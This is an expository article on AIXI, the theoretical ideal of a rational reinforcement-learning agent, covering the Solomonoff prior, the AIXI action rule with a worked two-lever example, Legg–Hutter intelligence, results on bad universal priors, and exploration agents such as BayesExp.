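# AIXI as an ideal of rational agency, and its treatment of uncomputable possibilities

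## What is AIXI?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of a rational agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) to answer the theoretical question of what a perfectly intelligent system would do if it had unlimited computing power but no idea what kind of world it was in. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could generate and treats those with shorter programs as more likely. It rules out worlds that its experience contradicts, and at each moment it takes the action with the highest expected reward across the remaining worlds. No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation depends on quantities that no program can compute, so it can serve only as an ideal.

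AIXI gives no weight to the possibility that the world contains something no program could reproduce, and researchers who study induction disagree about whether a perfect reasoner should be restricted in this way. AIXI's definition combines two theories that were otherwise unconnected, according to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). These are Ray Solomonoff's theory of universal induction, which describes how to predict, and sequential decision theory, which describes how to choose when one choice leads to the next. In AIXI, both are based on the idea of a computer program.

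### Programs and the halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that could carry out any fixed procedure. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) describes a version with a finite table of rules, an endless tape of cells that each hold a 0, a 1 or a blank, and a head that scans one cell at a time. At each step, the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head determine which rule applies. The rule makes the machine either write a symbol or move one cell left or right, and it sets the next state. If no rule applies, the machine halts, and the string under the head is its output. Turing based the machine on a person doing sums on squared paper. He allowed only finitely many symbols because an infinite alphabet would contain symbols too alike for anyone to tell apart.

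A Turing machine's table of rules is finite, so one can write it as a string of bits and list all the Turing machines in order as $T_1$, $T_2$, $T_3$ and so on. A universal Turing machine takes a number $i$ and a string $x$ and does whatever $T_i$ would do with $x$. A program is then a string of bits on the universal machine's tape. There are infinitely many universal machines, and the shortest program for a job may be longer on one than on another, much as the same job may take one line in one programming language and a page in another. The difference is at most the length of a program that translates between the two machines, which is the same for every job but can be large.

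Python, the lambda calculus and Conway's Game of Life can compute exactly the same functions as Turing machines. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these functions include everything a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. A function is computable if some program finishes with the right value for every input. A real number such as π is computable if some program can calculate it to any desired accuracy.

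Some well-defined questions fall outside this class. The best known is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given machine will ever stop on a given input. No program solves it in every case. To see why, suppose there were a program $H$ that takes a pair of numbers $(i, j)$, always finishes, and outputs 1 if $T_i$ halts on input $j$ and 0 if it runs forever. We could then write a second program, $D$, that takes a number $i$ and runs $H$ on $(i, i)$. If $H$ outputs 1, $D$ loops forever, and if $H$ outputs 0, $D$ halts. Since $D$ is a program, it has a number in the list, say $d$. If $D$ halts when run on $d$, then $H$ outputs 1 for $(d, d)$, so $D$ loops. If $D$ loops, then $H$ outputs 0, so $D$ halts. Both cases are contradictory, so $H$ cannot exist. Computer scientists call an imaginary device that does $H$'s job a halting oracle.

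If a program halts, anyone can confirm it by running the program and waiting, but no amount of waiting confirms that a program will run forever. One example of what this means for approximation is the number whose $n$th binary digit is 1 if the $n$th program halts and 0 otherwise. A program can approximate this number by starting with every digit at 0, running all the programs side by side, giving each a little more time in turn, and switching a digit to 1 when its program halts. The estimate never falls, and it approaches the true value, but one can never tell how many digits still have to change. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below in this way, even if one can never tell how close the estimate is. If the estimates may fall as well as rise but still converge to the right value, the quantity is limit computable. The central object in AIXI is lower semicomputable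 but not computable.

### The Solomonoff prior

Solomonoff published "A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference" in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, relate it to a much older disagreement about which theories to keep. Epicurus held that we should keep every theory consistent with the observations, while William of Occam held that we should keep only the simplest. Solomonoff's method keeps every consistent theory, as Epicurus wanted, but gives simpler ones more weight, in the spirit of Occam. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then adjusts the weights as data come in.

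Solomonoff induction treats all induction as prediction. Whatever someone has observed so far becomes a string of bits, $x$, and the task is to give a probability for the next bit. Treating all strings of the same length as equally likely would make learning impossible, because even after a million 1s in a row, the next bit would still be 1 with probability one half. Solomonoff instead treated programs of the same length as equally likely. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* assumes that some program outputs the world's history and that we know nothing about the program, so we can treat each of its bits as a coin flip.

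For this purpose the universal machine, $U$, has to be of a kind called monotone. It reads its program from left to right and may print output along the way, but it can never erase what it has printed. A finite program can print for ever by going round a loop. The Solomonoff prior $M(x)$ is the probability that $U$, fed with coin flips, prints something that begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,x \sqsubseteq U(p)} 2^{-|p|}$$

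Here $p$ is a program, $|p|$ is its length in bits, and $U(p)$ is what the machine prints when it runs $p$. The symbol $\sqsubseteq$ means "is the beginning of", so the sum covers every program whose output starts with $x$. Each program ends at the last bit the machine reads before it finishes printing $x$, so a program padded with junk bits is not counted again. The term $2^{-|p|}$ is the chance that $|p|$ fair coin flips produce $p$.

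These terms add up to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. No program in the sum is the beginning of another, so each program $p$ can be assigned a separate interval of length $2^{-|p|}$ on the line from 0 to 1. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 take up $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac18$ and $\tfrac18$, which fills the line exactly. The inequality lets us convert program lengths into probabilities.

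Short programs dominate the sum. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(x)}$ because that program alone contributes that amount. By a standard bound, the complexity of the number one million is at most about 29 bits plus a constant that depends on the machine, and specifying a string of a million 1s takes hardly any more. A typical string of a million coin flips has no description much shorter than itself. The Solomonoff prior therefore gives the string of 1s a far higher probability than a typical string of coin flips of the same length.

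$M$ is a semimeasure, which is like a probability distribution except that it may lose probability as a string is extended. Some programs print $x$ and then stop, or run forever without printing more. These count towards $M(x)$ but not towards $M(x0)$ or $M(x1)$, the values for $x$ followed by 0 and by 1, so $M(x0) + M(x1)$ is less than $M(x)$. Rescaling would correct this, but as Hutter observed in 2000, the rescaled version is no longer lower semicomputable. $M$ itself is lower semicomputable because we can approach its value from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ to the estimate each time a program $p$ prints a string that starts with $x$.

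So far the hypotheses look deterministic, each program printing one fixed history. That seems to leave out a hypothesis like "the next bit is a fair coin flip". It is there all the same. The input to a universal machine begins with a description of some other machine $T$, and the universal machine then runs $T$ on the rest of the tape. Random input therefore does two jobs, as the first stretch of bits picks out a machine and the remainder supplies that machine with coin flips. If $T$ simply copies its input to its output, the result is a fair coin. Coin flips fed to any monotone machine give a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some machine in this way. Grouping the programs by the machine they describe gives the same $M$ in a second form:

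$$M(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x)$$

The Greek letter $\nu$ (nu) runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Each is a possible law for the data, $\nu(x)$ is the probability the law assigns to $x$, and $w_\nu$ is the law's prior weight. In the derivation just given, $w_\nu$ is the chance that random bits begin with a description of $\nu$, and the two forms agree exactly. Hutter's papers use the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for the law, which makes the two forms agree up to a constant factor. No term of the sum is negative, so with either weight $M(x)$ is at least $w_\nu\,\nu(x)$ for every law in the class. Theorists have relied on this property, called dominance, to prove most of their results about $M$.

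Prediction follows by ordinary conditional probability. If $b$ is a candidate for the next bit, then

$$M(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x)} = \sum_\nu w_\nu(x)\,\nu(b \mid x), \qquad w_\nu(x) = \frac{w_\nu\,\nu(x)}{M(x)}$$

The formula on the right is Bayes' rule. The weight of a law after seeing $x$ is its old weight times the probability it gave to $x$, divided by the sum of these products over all laws. Suppose the fair-coin law starts with four times the weight of the law "always 1". Each 1 halves the fair coin's weight relative to that of "always 1". After two 1s the weights are equal, and after ten, "always 1" is 256 times as probable as the fair coin. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that predictions made with $M$ converge on the true probabilities if the data come from a computable distribution.

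### From prediction to action

According to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, the theory then did not advance for more than twenty years, until the work on AIXI began. Solomonoff's predictor predicts a sequence that it cannot influence. But when an agent plays chess or looks for food, its actions affect what it sees next, and it prefers some outcomes to others.

In Hutter's setting, an agent and its environment interact in a cycle. At each step $t$, the agent sends an action $a_t$ to the environment, which returns a percept $e_t$ made up of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of actions and percepts. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the agent and environment as two Turing machines, each writing on a tape that the other reads. Their roles are symmetrical except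 that only the agent tries to collect reward.

The agent aims for a large total reward, and the next reward alone would be a poor guide to that. In a series of chess games where a win earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, an agent that looked only one move ahead could not tell good moves from bad for most of each game. Hutter also does not assume that situations recur. He has in mind percepts as rich as a video image and a lifetime of perhaps $2^{32}$ cycles, which is far too short for the agent to meet every possible percept. The whole history therefore serves as the "state" used in simpler theories, and no state repeats.

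If the agent knew the probabilities with which its environment responds, finding the best policy would be a matter of calculation. Hutter says that there is "nothing remarkable" in this half of the theory, which he credits to sequential decision theory. His own step was to put a relative of the Solomonoff prior where the known probabilities would go. This is the universal mixture, written $\xi$ (xi), from which the agent gets the last two letters of its name. In the notation of Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*,

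$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

The expression $e_{1:t}$ stands for the percepts from step 1 to step $t$, and $a_{1:t}$ for the actions. The double bar separates the percepts, to which the mixture assigns a probability, from the actions, which it takes as input and does not predict. $\mathcal{M}$ is the hypothesis class, the set of environments that get positive weight. It contains all the lower semicomputable semimeasures in which a percept may depend on past actions but never on future ones. The weights $w_\nu$ are positive, add up to at most 1, and come from the chosen universal machine. As with $M$, one can also write $\xi$ as a sum of $2^{-|q|}$ over programs $q$, in this case the programs that output exactly the percepts $e_{1:t}$ when given the actions $a_{1:t}$. The two versions again agree up to a constant factor.

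AIXI's choice at step $t$, for an agent that will live until step $m$, is then

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,(r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_m)\;\, \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The bracket is the total reward along one possible future, and $\xi$ gives the weight of that future together with the history so far. Each $\sum$ in effect averages over the percepts that might arrive at a step. Each $\max$ gives the value of the best action at a step, while the $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action itself. Dividing by the probability of the history so far would make the weights conditional, but that probability is the same for every action, so the ranking would not change.

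The maxima and sums alternate in the same order as the agent's actions and percepts. The agent chooses $a_{t+1}$ after seeing $e_t$, so its choice can depend on $e_t$, and the $\max$ for step $t+1$ therefore goes inside the sum over $e_t$. If all the maxima came first, the agent would commit to a fixed list of actions and could not use anything it learned along the way. Under the actual rule, an action that yields information is worth more because later actions can use that information, so Hutter did not need to add a separate bonus for curiosity.

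The rule can also be stated in terms of policies. For each policy, AIXI takes every program $q$ that fits the history and calculates the total reward from the present step to step $m$ when the policy and program run together. It averages these totals, giving each program the weight $2^{-|q|}$, and follows the policy with the highest average. Hutter proved that the two statements of the rule pick the same actions.

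The end point $m$ looks like a technicality, but Hutter calls the choice of how far ahead to look the only significant arbitrariness in the model. With no end point the totals can be infinite, and a policy that earns 1 at every step would tie with one that earns 1 at every second step. Discounting is the usual remedy. A discount function gives each step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k$ of zero or more, with a finite sum over all steps, and the value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ after a history $h$ becomes

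$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \cdots\big], \qquad \Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \cdots$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the futures that $\nu$ makes possible when the agent follows $\pi$. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 if the rewards lie there. With $\gamma_k = 2^{-k}$ the first step counts for a half, the second for a quarter, and the whole future for 1. Setting $\gamma_k$ to 1 up to step $m$ and to 0 afterwards gives back the fixed lifetime, apart from the scaling. AIXI is the policy with the highest value when $\nu$ is the universal mixture $\xi$. Finite sets of actions and percepts, together with bounded rewards, guarantee that a best policy exists, though there may be several, and the definition leaves it open how the agent should break a tie.

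AIXI is even harder to compute than the mixture it plans with, for two reasons. The first is that actions can tie. If two actions differ in value, approximating both values for long enough will show which is better, but no finite amount of approximation can establish that the values are exactly equal. The second is that some programs stop producing percepts. With discounting over an endless future, the long formula, as its end point $m$ goes to infinity, counts only futures in which percepts keep arriving forever, and determining whether they will is a problem related to the halting problem. Leike and Hutter showed that, for a suitable universal machine, AIXI in this form is not even limit computable. They also showed that an agent is limit computable if it adds up value one step at a time, counting each reward as it arrives, and accepts any action within a small margin of the best.

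### Two levers and three programs

A miniature case shows the machinery at work. An agent has two levers, left and right, and two steps to live. Suppose that only three environments are possible, with programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits:

- Environment A (2 bits): the left lever always pays 1.
- Environment B (3 bits): the right lever always pays 1.
- Environment C (5 bits): the left lever pays 1 from the second step on.

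All other pulls give a reward of 0. The raw weights are $2^{-2}$, $2^{-3}$ and $2^{-5}$, or $\tfrac{8}{32}$, $\tfrac{4}{32}$ and $\tfrac{1}{32}$. They add up to only $\tfrac{13}{32}$ because other programs would have the rest of the weight in the full mixture. Scaled to add up to 1, they are $\tfrac{8}{13}$, $\tfrac{4}{13}$ and $\tfrac{1}{13}$.

Suppose the agent pulls left first. With probability $\tfrac{8}{13}$ the environment is A and the lever pays 1. The agent then knows where it is, pulls left again, and ends with 2. With probability $\tfrac{5}{13}$ the lever pays nothing, and Bayes' rule has work to do. Environment A gave this outcome probability 0, so its weight drops to 0. B and C each gave it probability 1, so they keep their old weights, and dividing by the total of $\tfrac{5}{13}$ gives

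$$w_B = \frac{4/13}{5/13} = \frac45, \qquad w_C = \frac{1/13}{5/13} = \frac15$$

The right lever is now worth $\tfrac45$ and the left lever $\tfrac15$, so the agent switches to the right. Pulling left first is therefore worth

$$\frac{8}{13}\cdot 2 + \frac{5}{13}\cdot\frac45 = \frac{20}{13}$$

If the agent pulls right first, the lever gives a reward of 1 with probability $\tfrac{4}{13}$. The environment must then be B, and the total is again 2. With probability $\tfrac{9}{13}$ the lever gives no reward, which leaves A with probability $\tfrac89$ and C with probability $\tfrac19$. In both, the left lever gives a reward of 1 at the second step, so the agent is certain to get a total of 1. The expected value of pulling right first is $\tfrac{4}{13}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{9}{13}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{17}{13}$, and AIXI, restricted to these three environments, pulls left.

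The second way of stating the rule, with whole policies matched against whole programs, gives the same answer:

| Policy | Total in A | Total in B | Total in C | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then left again if it paid, otherwise right | 2 | 1 | 0 | 20/13 |
| Left both times | 2 | 0 | 1 | 17/13 |
| Right, then right again if it paid, otherwise left | 1 | 2 | 1 | 17/13 |
| Right both times | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8/13 |

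Pulling the right lever is more informative. Whatever happens, the agent then knows which lever will give a reward next, whereas a failure on the left leaves some doubt. Pulling right first raises the expected reward at the second step by $\tfrac{1}{13}$ but lowers it at the first by $\tfrac{4}{13}$, so pulling left first is better here. If C had a program of 3 bits instead of 5, the weights would be $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$, and either first pull would give an expected total reward of $\tfrac54$, even though the left lever would still be twice as likely to give a reward immediately.

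Suppose the agent takes a third step, and it has received no reward for going left, then right, then left again. This history refutes all three environments, so the miniature mixture gives it probability zero, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. AIXI with its full hypothesis class never has this problem, because every finite sequence of percepts is printed by some program, if only one that quotes it bit by bit. Some hypothesis therefore always survives, whatever produced the data.

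## In what sense is AIXI an ideal agent?

Hutter and others have called AIXI optimal in several senses. The results about prediction are strong, and the choice of universal machine affects them only by a constant. The results about action are much weaker, because most of them either hold only relative to that choice or are true of every agent.

### Prediction

Solomonoff's convergence theorem concerns data that come from a computable probability law, $\mu$. The predictor $M$ does not know $\mu$, but $\mu$ is one of the laws in its mixture, with prior weight $w_\mu$. Dominance therefore limits how far $M$ can stray from the true probabilities over the whole of an endless sequence:

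$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,\log_2 \frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the data before step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data that $\mu$ might produce. The right-hand side does not grow with time, so the differences must shrink to zero. The bound follows from log loss, the penalty of $-\log_2 p$ bits for giving probability $p$ to what then happens. By dominance, $M$'s total log loss can never exceed that of a predictor that knows $\mu$ by more than $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$ bits, and inaccurate predictions add to this excess on average. If $w_\mu$ is $2^{-100}$, the right-hand side is about 35. $M$'s probability for the next bit then differs from $\mu$'s by 0.1 or more at no more than about 3,500 of the infinitely many steps, on average.

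Suppose we use $M$ to predict each bit by choosing the one to which it assigns the higher probability. If the data follow a fixed computable sequence whose shortest program has $K$ bits, we make at most $K$ errors. We make an error only when $M$ gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, so each error at least halves the probability that $M$ assigns to the data so far. That probability starts at no more than 1 and never falls below $2^{-K}$, so it can be halved at most $K$ times.

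With random data, even a predictor that uses $\mu$ itself makes errors. Hutter showed in 2001 that if such a predictor makes $E$ errors on average, $M$ makes at most $E + O(\sqrt{E})$, so the excess grows no faster than the square root of $E$. One explicit bound is $E + 2D + 2\sqrt{ED}$, where $D = \ln(1/w_\mu)$. For example, if a coin lands heads three times out of four, someone who knows the bias always guesses heads and makes about 250,000 errors in a million tosses. If the law again has weight $2^{-100}$, $M$ makes at most about 8,500 more, an excess of 3.4 per cent. After a hundred million tosses, the excess is at most a third of one per cent.

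Changing the universal machine changes the bound on errors for a fixed sequence by at most the length of the translator between the two machines. But if the shortest program for a sequence has more than $m$ bits, the bound allows an error at every one of the first $m$ steps. The theorems also assume a computable source. Even without that assumption, dominance guarantees that $M$'s log loss on any data is never much worse than that of a given computable predictor.

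AIXI inherits part of this. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that for any policy the agent follows, the mixture's estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value therefore becomes accurate, but its estimates for other policies may stay wrong. A pure predictor doesn't have this problem, because it sees the next bit whatever it guessed.

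### Reward and intelligence

No agent can do best in every environment. Suppose that in one environment, pulling the left lever at the first step brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on, while pulling the right lever brings 0, and that in another environment the levers are swapped. Short programs produce both environments. The agent must choose a lever before seeing anything, and either choice leaves it with 0 forever in one of them.

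*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIXI as optimal on average. No agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, though AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. This follows almost directly from the definition, since AIXI chooses its actions to maximise that expected reward, so the result is interesting only to the extent that the prior is reasonable.

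Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a measure of intelligence in 2007. They had collected definitions from many academic fields and condensed them into the idea that an intelligent agent can achieve its goals in a wide range of environments. The Legg–Hutter intelligence of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\, V^\pi_\nu = V^\pi_\xi$$

where each value is the one at the start of the agent's life. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy scores exactly 0 or exactly 1, because the class includes an environment that always gives 1 and another that always gives 0. AIXI has the highest score by construction. The lowest belongs to an agent that does the same calculation in order to minimise reward. No computable agent can match AIXI's score, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that one can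 come as close as we like by storing AIXI's first $k$ actions in a table. With a large enough $k$, discounting makes everything after the table runs out nearly worthless.

AIXI still serves as the upper bound in current work. Genewein, Legg, Hutter and colleagues place human-level AI and superintelligence on a continuum of Legg–Hutter scores, with AIXI at the upper end, which real systems can only approach. They add that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and that AIXI is certain to win only as the set widens towards all computable tasks. They concede that the choice of universal machine, which theorists often treat as irrelevant, may matter in practice.

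### Standards that do not mention the prior

Hutter also looked for senses of "optimal" that do not depend on the weights. One is Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal. Every weight is positive, so a policy that improved on AIXI in this way would also have a higher weighted average, but AIXI's weighted average is already the highest possible.

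Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from other policies, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy $\pi$ and any rival that might improve on it, there is a history at which the two choose different actions. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever if it takes another. The rival does worse in that environment, so it is not a Pareto improvement. Even an agent that always pulls the left lever is therefore Pareto optimal. The result also holds for the class of environments with finitely many internal states, because the environment in the proof belongs to that class.

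Hutter's other standard concerns learning. A policy is self-optimising in a class of environments if its value approaches the best attainable value in each of them as the agent gains experience. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy can do this in a class, a Bayesian agent with a mixture over that class can too. The theorem covers ergodic Markov decision processes, provided that the agent looks further and further ahead over time. In these environments the next percept depends only on the current percept and action, and the agent can always get back to where it was, so no mistake is permanent.

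AIXI's own class of environments is far larger, and no policy is self-optimising in all of them. Hutter's theorem therefore supports Bayesian agents with a narrower class of hypotheses than AIXI's, but gives no guarantee for AIXI.

### A derivation from principles

One can also defend an ideal by deriving it from principles instead of proving how well it performs. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, start with an agent that sees a sequence one bit at a time and must choose a program that predicts it. The agent receives a reward $R_{i,j}$ if it picks program $i$ and the sequence comes from program $j$. They then impose four principles, which they call computability, rationality, indifference and time consistency.

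The rationality principle restricts which bets the agent accepts. A bet assigns a gain or loss $r_j$ to each program $j$ that might be the source. An agent that would accept both of two bets must also accept their sum and any positive multiple of either. It must accept any bet that cannot lose, and it must not reject one that is sure to win. If it rejects a bet, it must accept the reverse bet. Sunehag and Hutter show that an agent that follows these rules acts as if it had given each program a weight $p_j$ of zero or more. It accepts a bet when $\sum_j p_j r_j$ is positive and rejects it when the sum is negative. Their proof assumes that $r_j$ approaches zero as $j$ increases, which they admit is somewhat restrictive for AIXI.

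If the agent is indifferent between the two values of every bit of the program, its weights are those of the Solomonoff prior. Sunehag and Hutter illustrate this with a box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the code for the contents first separates fruit from vegetables and then apples from oranges, the carrot gets probability $\tfrac12$ and each fruit gets $\tfrac14$. If the code has one letter for each object, all three get $\tfrac13$. Indifference therefore determines a prior only once a code is chosen, and for the Solomonoff prior that code is the universal machine.

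Time consistency requires that new data not change the agent's relative preferences among the programs that fit the data. The agent therefore updates by Bayes' rule.

The restriction to computable hypotheses comes from the computability principle. Sunehag and Hutter did not want to stipulate what the agent believes, so they required only that it deliver a program that prints its predicted bits. This requirement is weak on its own, since for any finite string there is a program that prints it. But in their set-up a program also generates the data. The index $j$ in $R_{i,j}$ runs over programs, so the agent never has to consider a bet about any other kind of source. When they extend the argument to AIXI, they assume outright that the environment is computable.

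They acknowledge that this looks restrictive, and reply that the resulting mixture also covers random laws. But it covers only the random laws that a program fed with coin flips can produce. The derivation doesn't justify considering only such environments, so it supports reasoning as AIXI does only for someone who already does so.

### A prior that AIXI never tests

The choice of machine can harm an agent far more than it can harm a predictor. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, there is a universal mixture that makes AIXI follow $\pi$ for as long as it expects $\pi$ to bring more than some small amount of reward. They use an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ to define an environment $\nu$. While the agent acts as $\pi$ would, $\nu$ produces percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$. Once the agent departs from $\pi$, the reward is 0 forever.

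Since $\pi$ is computable, a program can check the agent's actions against it, so $\nu$ belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class. Nothing in the definition of a universal mixture prevents us from giving it a great deal of weight. For a small number $\varepsilon$, the new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Every environment in the class still has positive weight, as the definition requires.

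Suppose that AIXI plans with $\xi'$ and has followed $\pi$ so far. $\nu$ and $\xi$ have assigned the same probability to everything that has happened, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights at $\tfrac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$ for $\nu$ and $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$ for $\xi$. Continuing with $\pi$ is worth $V^\pi_\xi$ whichever of the two is right. Departing from $\pi$ is worth 0 if $\nu$ is right and at most 1 if $\xi$ is right, so its expected value is at most $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. AIXI therefore keeps following $\pi$ as long as $V^\pi_\xi$ is greater than $\varepsilon$.

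Let $\pi$ be the policy of always pulling the left lever, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.05. Suppose that the left lever always gives a reward of 0.1, that $\xi$ has come to predict this, and that the right lever would always give a reward of 1. AIXI gives $\nu$ a probability of about 0.95. It therefore values pulling right at no more than 0.048, even if it assumes that it would receive the maximum reward forever if $\nu$ were false. It values pulling left at 0.1, so it always pulls left. A single pull on the right would refute $\nu$, but pulling left leaves the probability of $\nu$ at 0.95, however many times AIXI does it. AIXI will deviate from $\pi$ only if the reward it expects from following $\pi$ becomes very low.

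Such a prior is hard to exclude as unnatural. Leike and Hutter consider requiring a machine to have short translators to and from some ordinary reference machine, but the bad machine can meet this requirement. By their estimates, the ordinary machine needs a translator of only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits to run on the bad one, which is 5 bits in the example. The translator in the other direction mainly has to describe $\pi$, and "always pull left" is a short description. A change of 5 bits raises the bound on a predictor's errors by 5, but it makes the agent with the levers lose nine tenths of the available reward at every step. The requirement also leaves an arbitrary choice of reference machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural choice by weighting universal machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but he found that no stable set of weights exists.

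The same construction works in very simple settings. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the matching prior then does worse than random guessing. It avoids this only if it values nothing beyond the next reward, because later losses then carry no weight.

Another machine makes an agent with $m$ steps to live indifferent between all policies. It uses the first $m$ bits of a program to scramble the agent's actions, then passes the scrambled actions to an ordinary machine. Since those bits are coin flips, the environment receives random actions whatever the agent does. This machine is easier to reject as unnatural, because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer.

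Leike also describes a machine that disables AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. AIXI*tl* runs only programs whose predicted rewards it can verify by formal proof. The machine gives the same outputs as an ordinary one, but it also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and would output an impossible value if it found one. Because arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, AIXI*tl* cannot prove that the machine will never output this value, so it never verifies any program.

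These results carry over to Legg–Hutter intelligence. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when measured with another, and for some choice of machine, doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, but allow that it may still serve as a gold standard.

Even with a sensible choice of machine, no agent that maximises expected reward under a universal mixture comes to act optimally in every computable environment, as Laurent Orseau proved. In Leike's version of the proof, a safe action gives a reward of $\tfrac12$ each time, while the alternative leads through a long stretch of zero rewards. AIXI explores this stretch at most a few times and then gives up for good. A second environment is identical until AIXI has given up, but from then on the alternative leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI has had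 the same experience in both, so it goes on collecting $\tfrac12$. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

### Adding exploration

Leike and Hutter trace these failures to discounting. An agent that values early rewards more than late ones cannot afford to explore for long, so it has to start exploiting what it knows while its beliefs still rest largely on its prior. One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own expectations recommend. The aim is then a property called weak asymptotic optimality:

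$$\frac1t \sum_{k=1}^{t} \Big(V^*_\mu(h_k) - V^\pi_\mu(h_k)\Big) \to 0$$

Here $h_k$ is the history at step $k$, $V^*_\mu$ is the best value any policy could achieve from there in the true environment $\mu$, and the convergence must occur with probability one in every environment of the class. The agent may keep falling short, as long as its average shortfall converges to zero. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can make the shortfall itself converge to zero in every computable environment. The agent has to keep exploring in case something has changed, and it may lose reward each time it explores.

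Lattimore's agent BayesExp, from 2013, is weakly asymptotically optimal whatever universal machine it uses. It switches between acting as AIXI would and seeking only information. At each decision it calculates how much it could learn about which environment it is in, measured by the expected fall in the entropy (uncertainty) of its beliefs. If the largest expected gain exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, it follows the most informative policy for a full effective horizon, the number of steps beyond which less than a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the discounted future remains. Otherwise, it takes one step as AIXI would.

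The threshold falls towards zero over time, so BayesExp eventually investigates any question that stays open. It explores for a whole horizon because the reward may lie at the end of a long unrewarding path, as in Orseau's example. The method fails if the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, because exploration then takes up too much of the agent's time for the average shortfall to vanish. No other deterministic policy can succeed in that case either.

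In the lever example, the agent has about 0.28 bits of uncertainty about whether $\nu$ is true, and pulling left does not reduce it. Once the threshold is low enough, BayesExp pulls right, gets a reward of 1 and discards $\nu$. Thompson sampling, which Leike proves to be asymptotically optimal in a similar sense, would also end up pulling right. It draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for an effective horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. About one draw in twenty would come from $\xi$, and some of those would lead it to pull right.

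Leike and Hutter doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good standard. An agent can meet it by falling into a trap where every policy earns almost nothing, because no available policy would then do better. BayesExp also has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If $\nu$ were true, BayesExp would still pull the right lever and lose all future reward. A stricter standard would measure the gap between the agent's total reward and that of the best policy from the beginning, which would include the reward lost in the trap. But Leike notes that no agent can keep that gap small in all environments, since some first steps are irreversible.

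Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI and is a co-author of the Genewein et al. paper, thinks the results about bad priors are natural and no great obstacle. In his view, a universal machine encodes some knowledge rather than neutrally expressing ignorance, because whether an idea is simple depends on the language used to express it. This also holds in pure prediction, but there the data eventually correct a poor choice of machine. An agent may never collect the data it needs because it judges the experiment too risky, and Wyeth considers it reasonable to decline in that case. He adds that AIXI can still learn if someone provides it with a suitable history. In the lever example, making AIXI pull right once and letting it see the reward would be enough.

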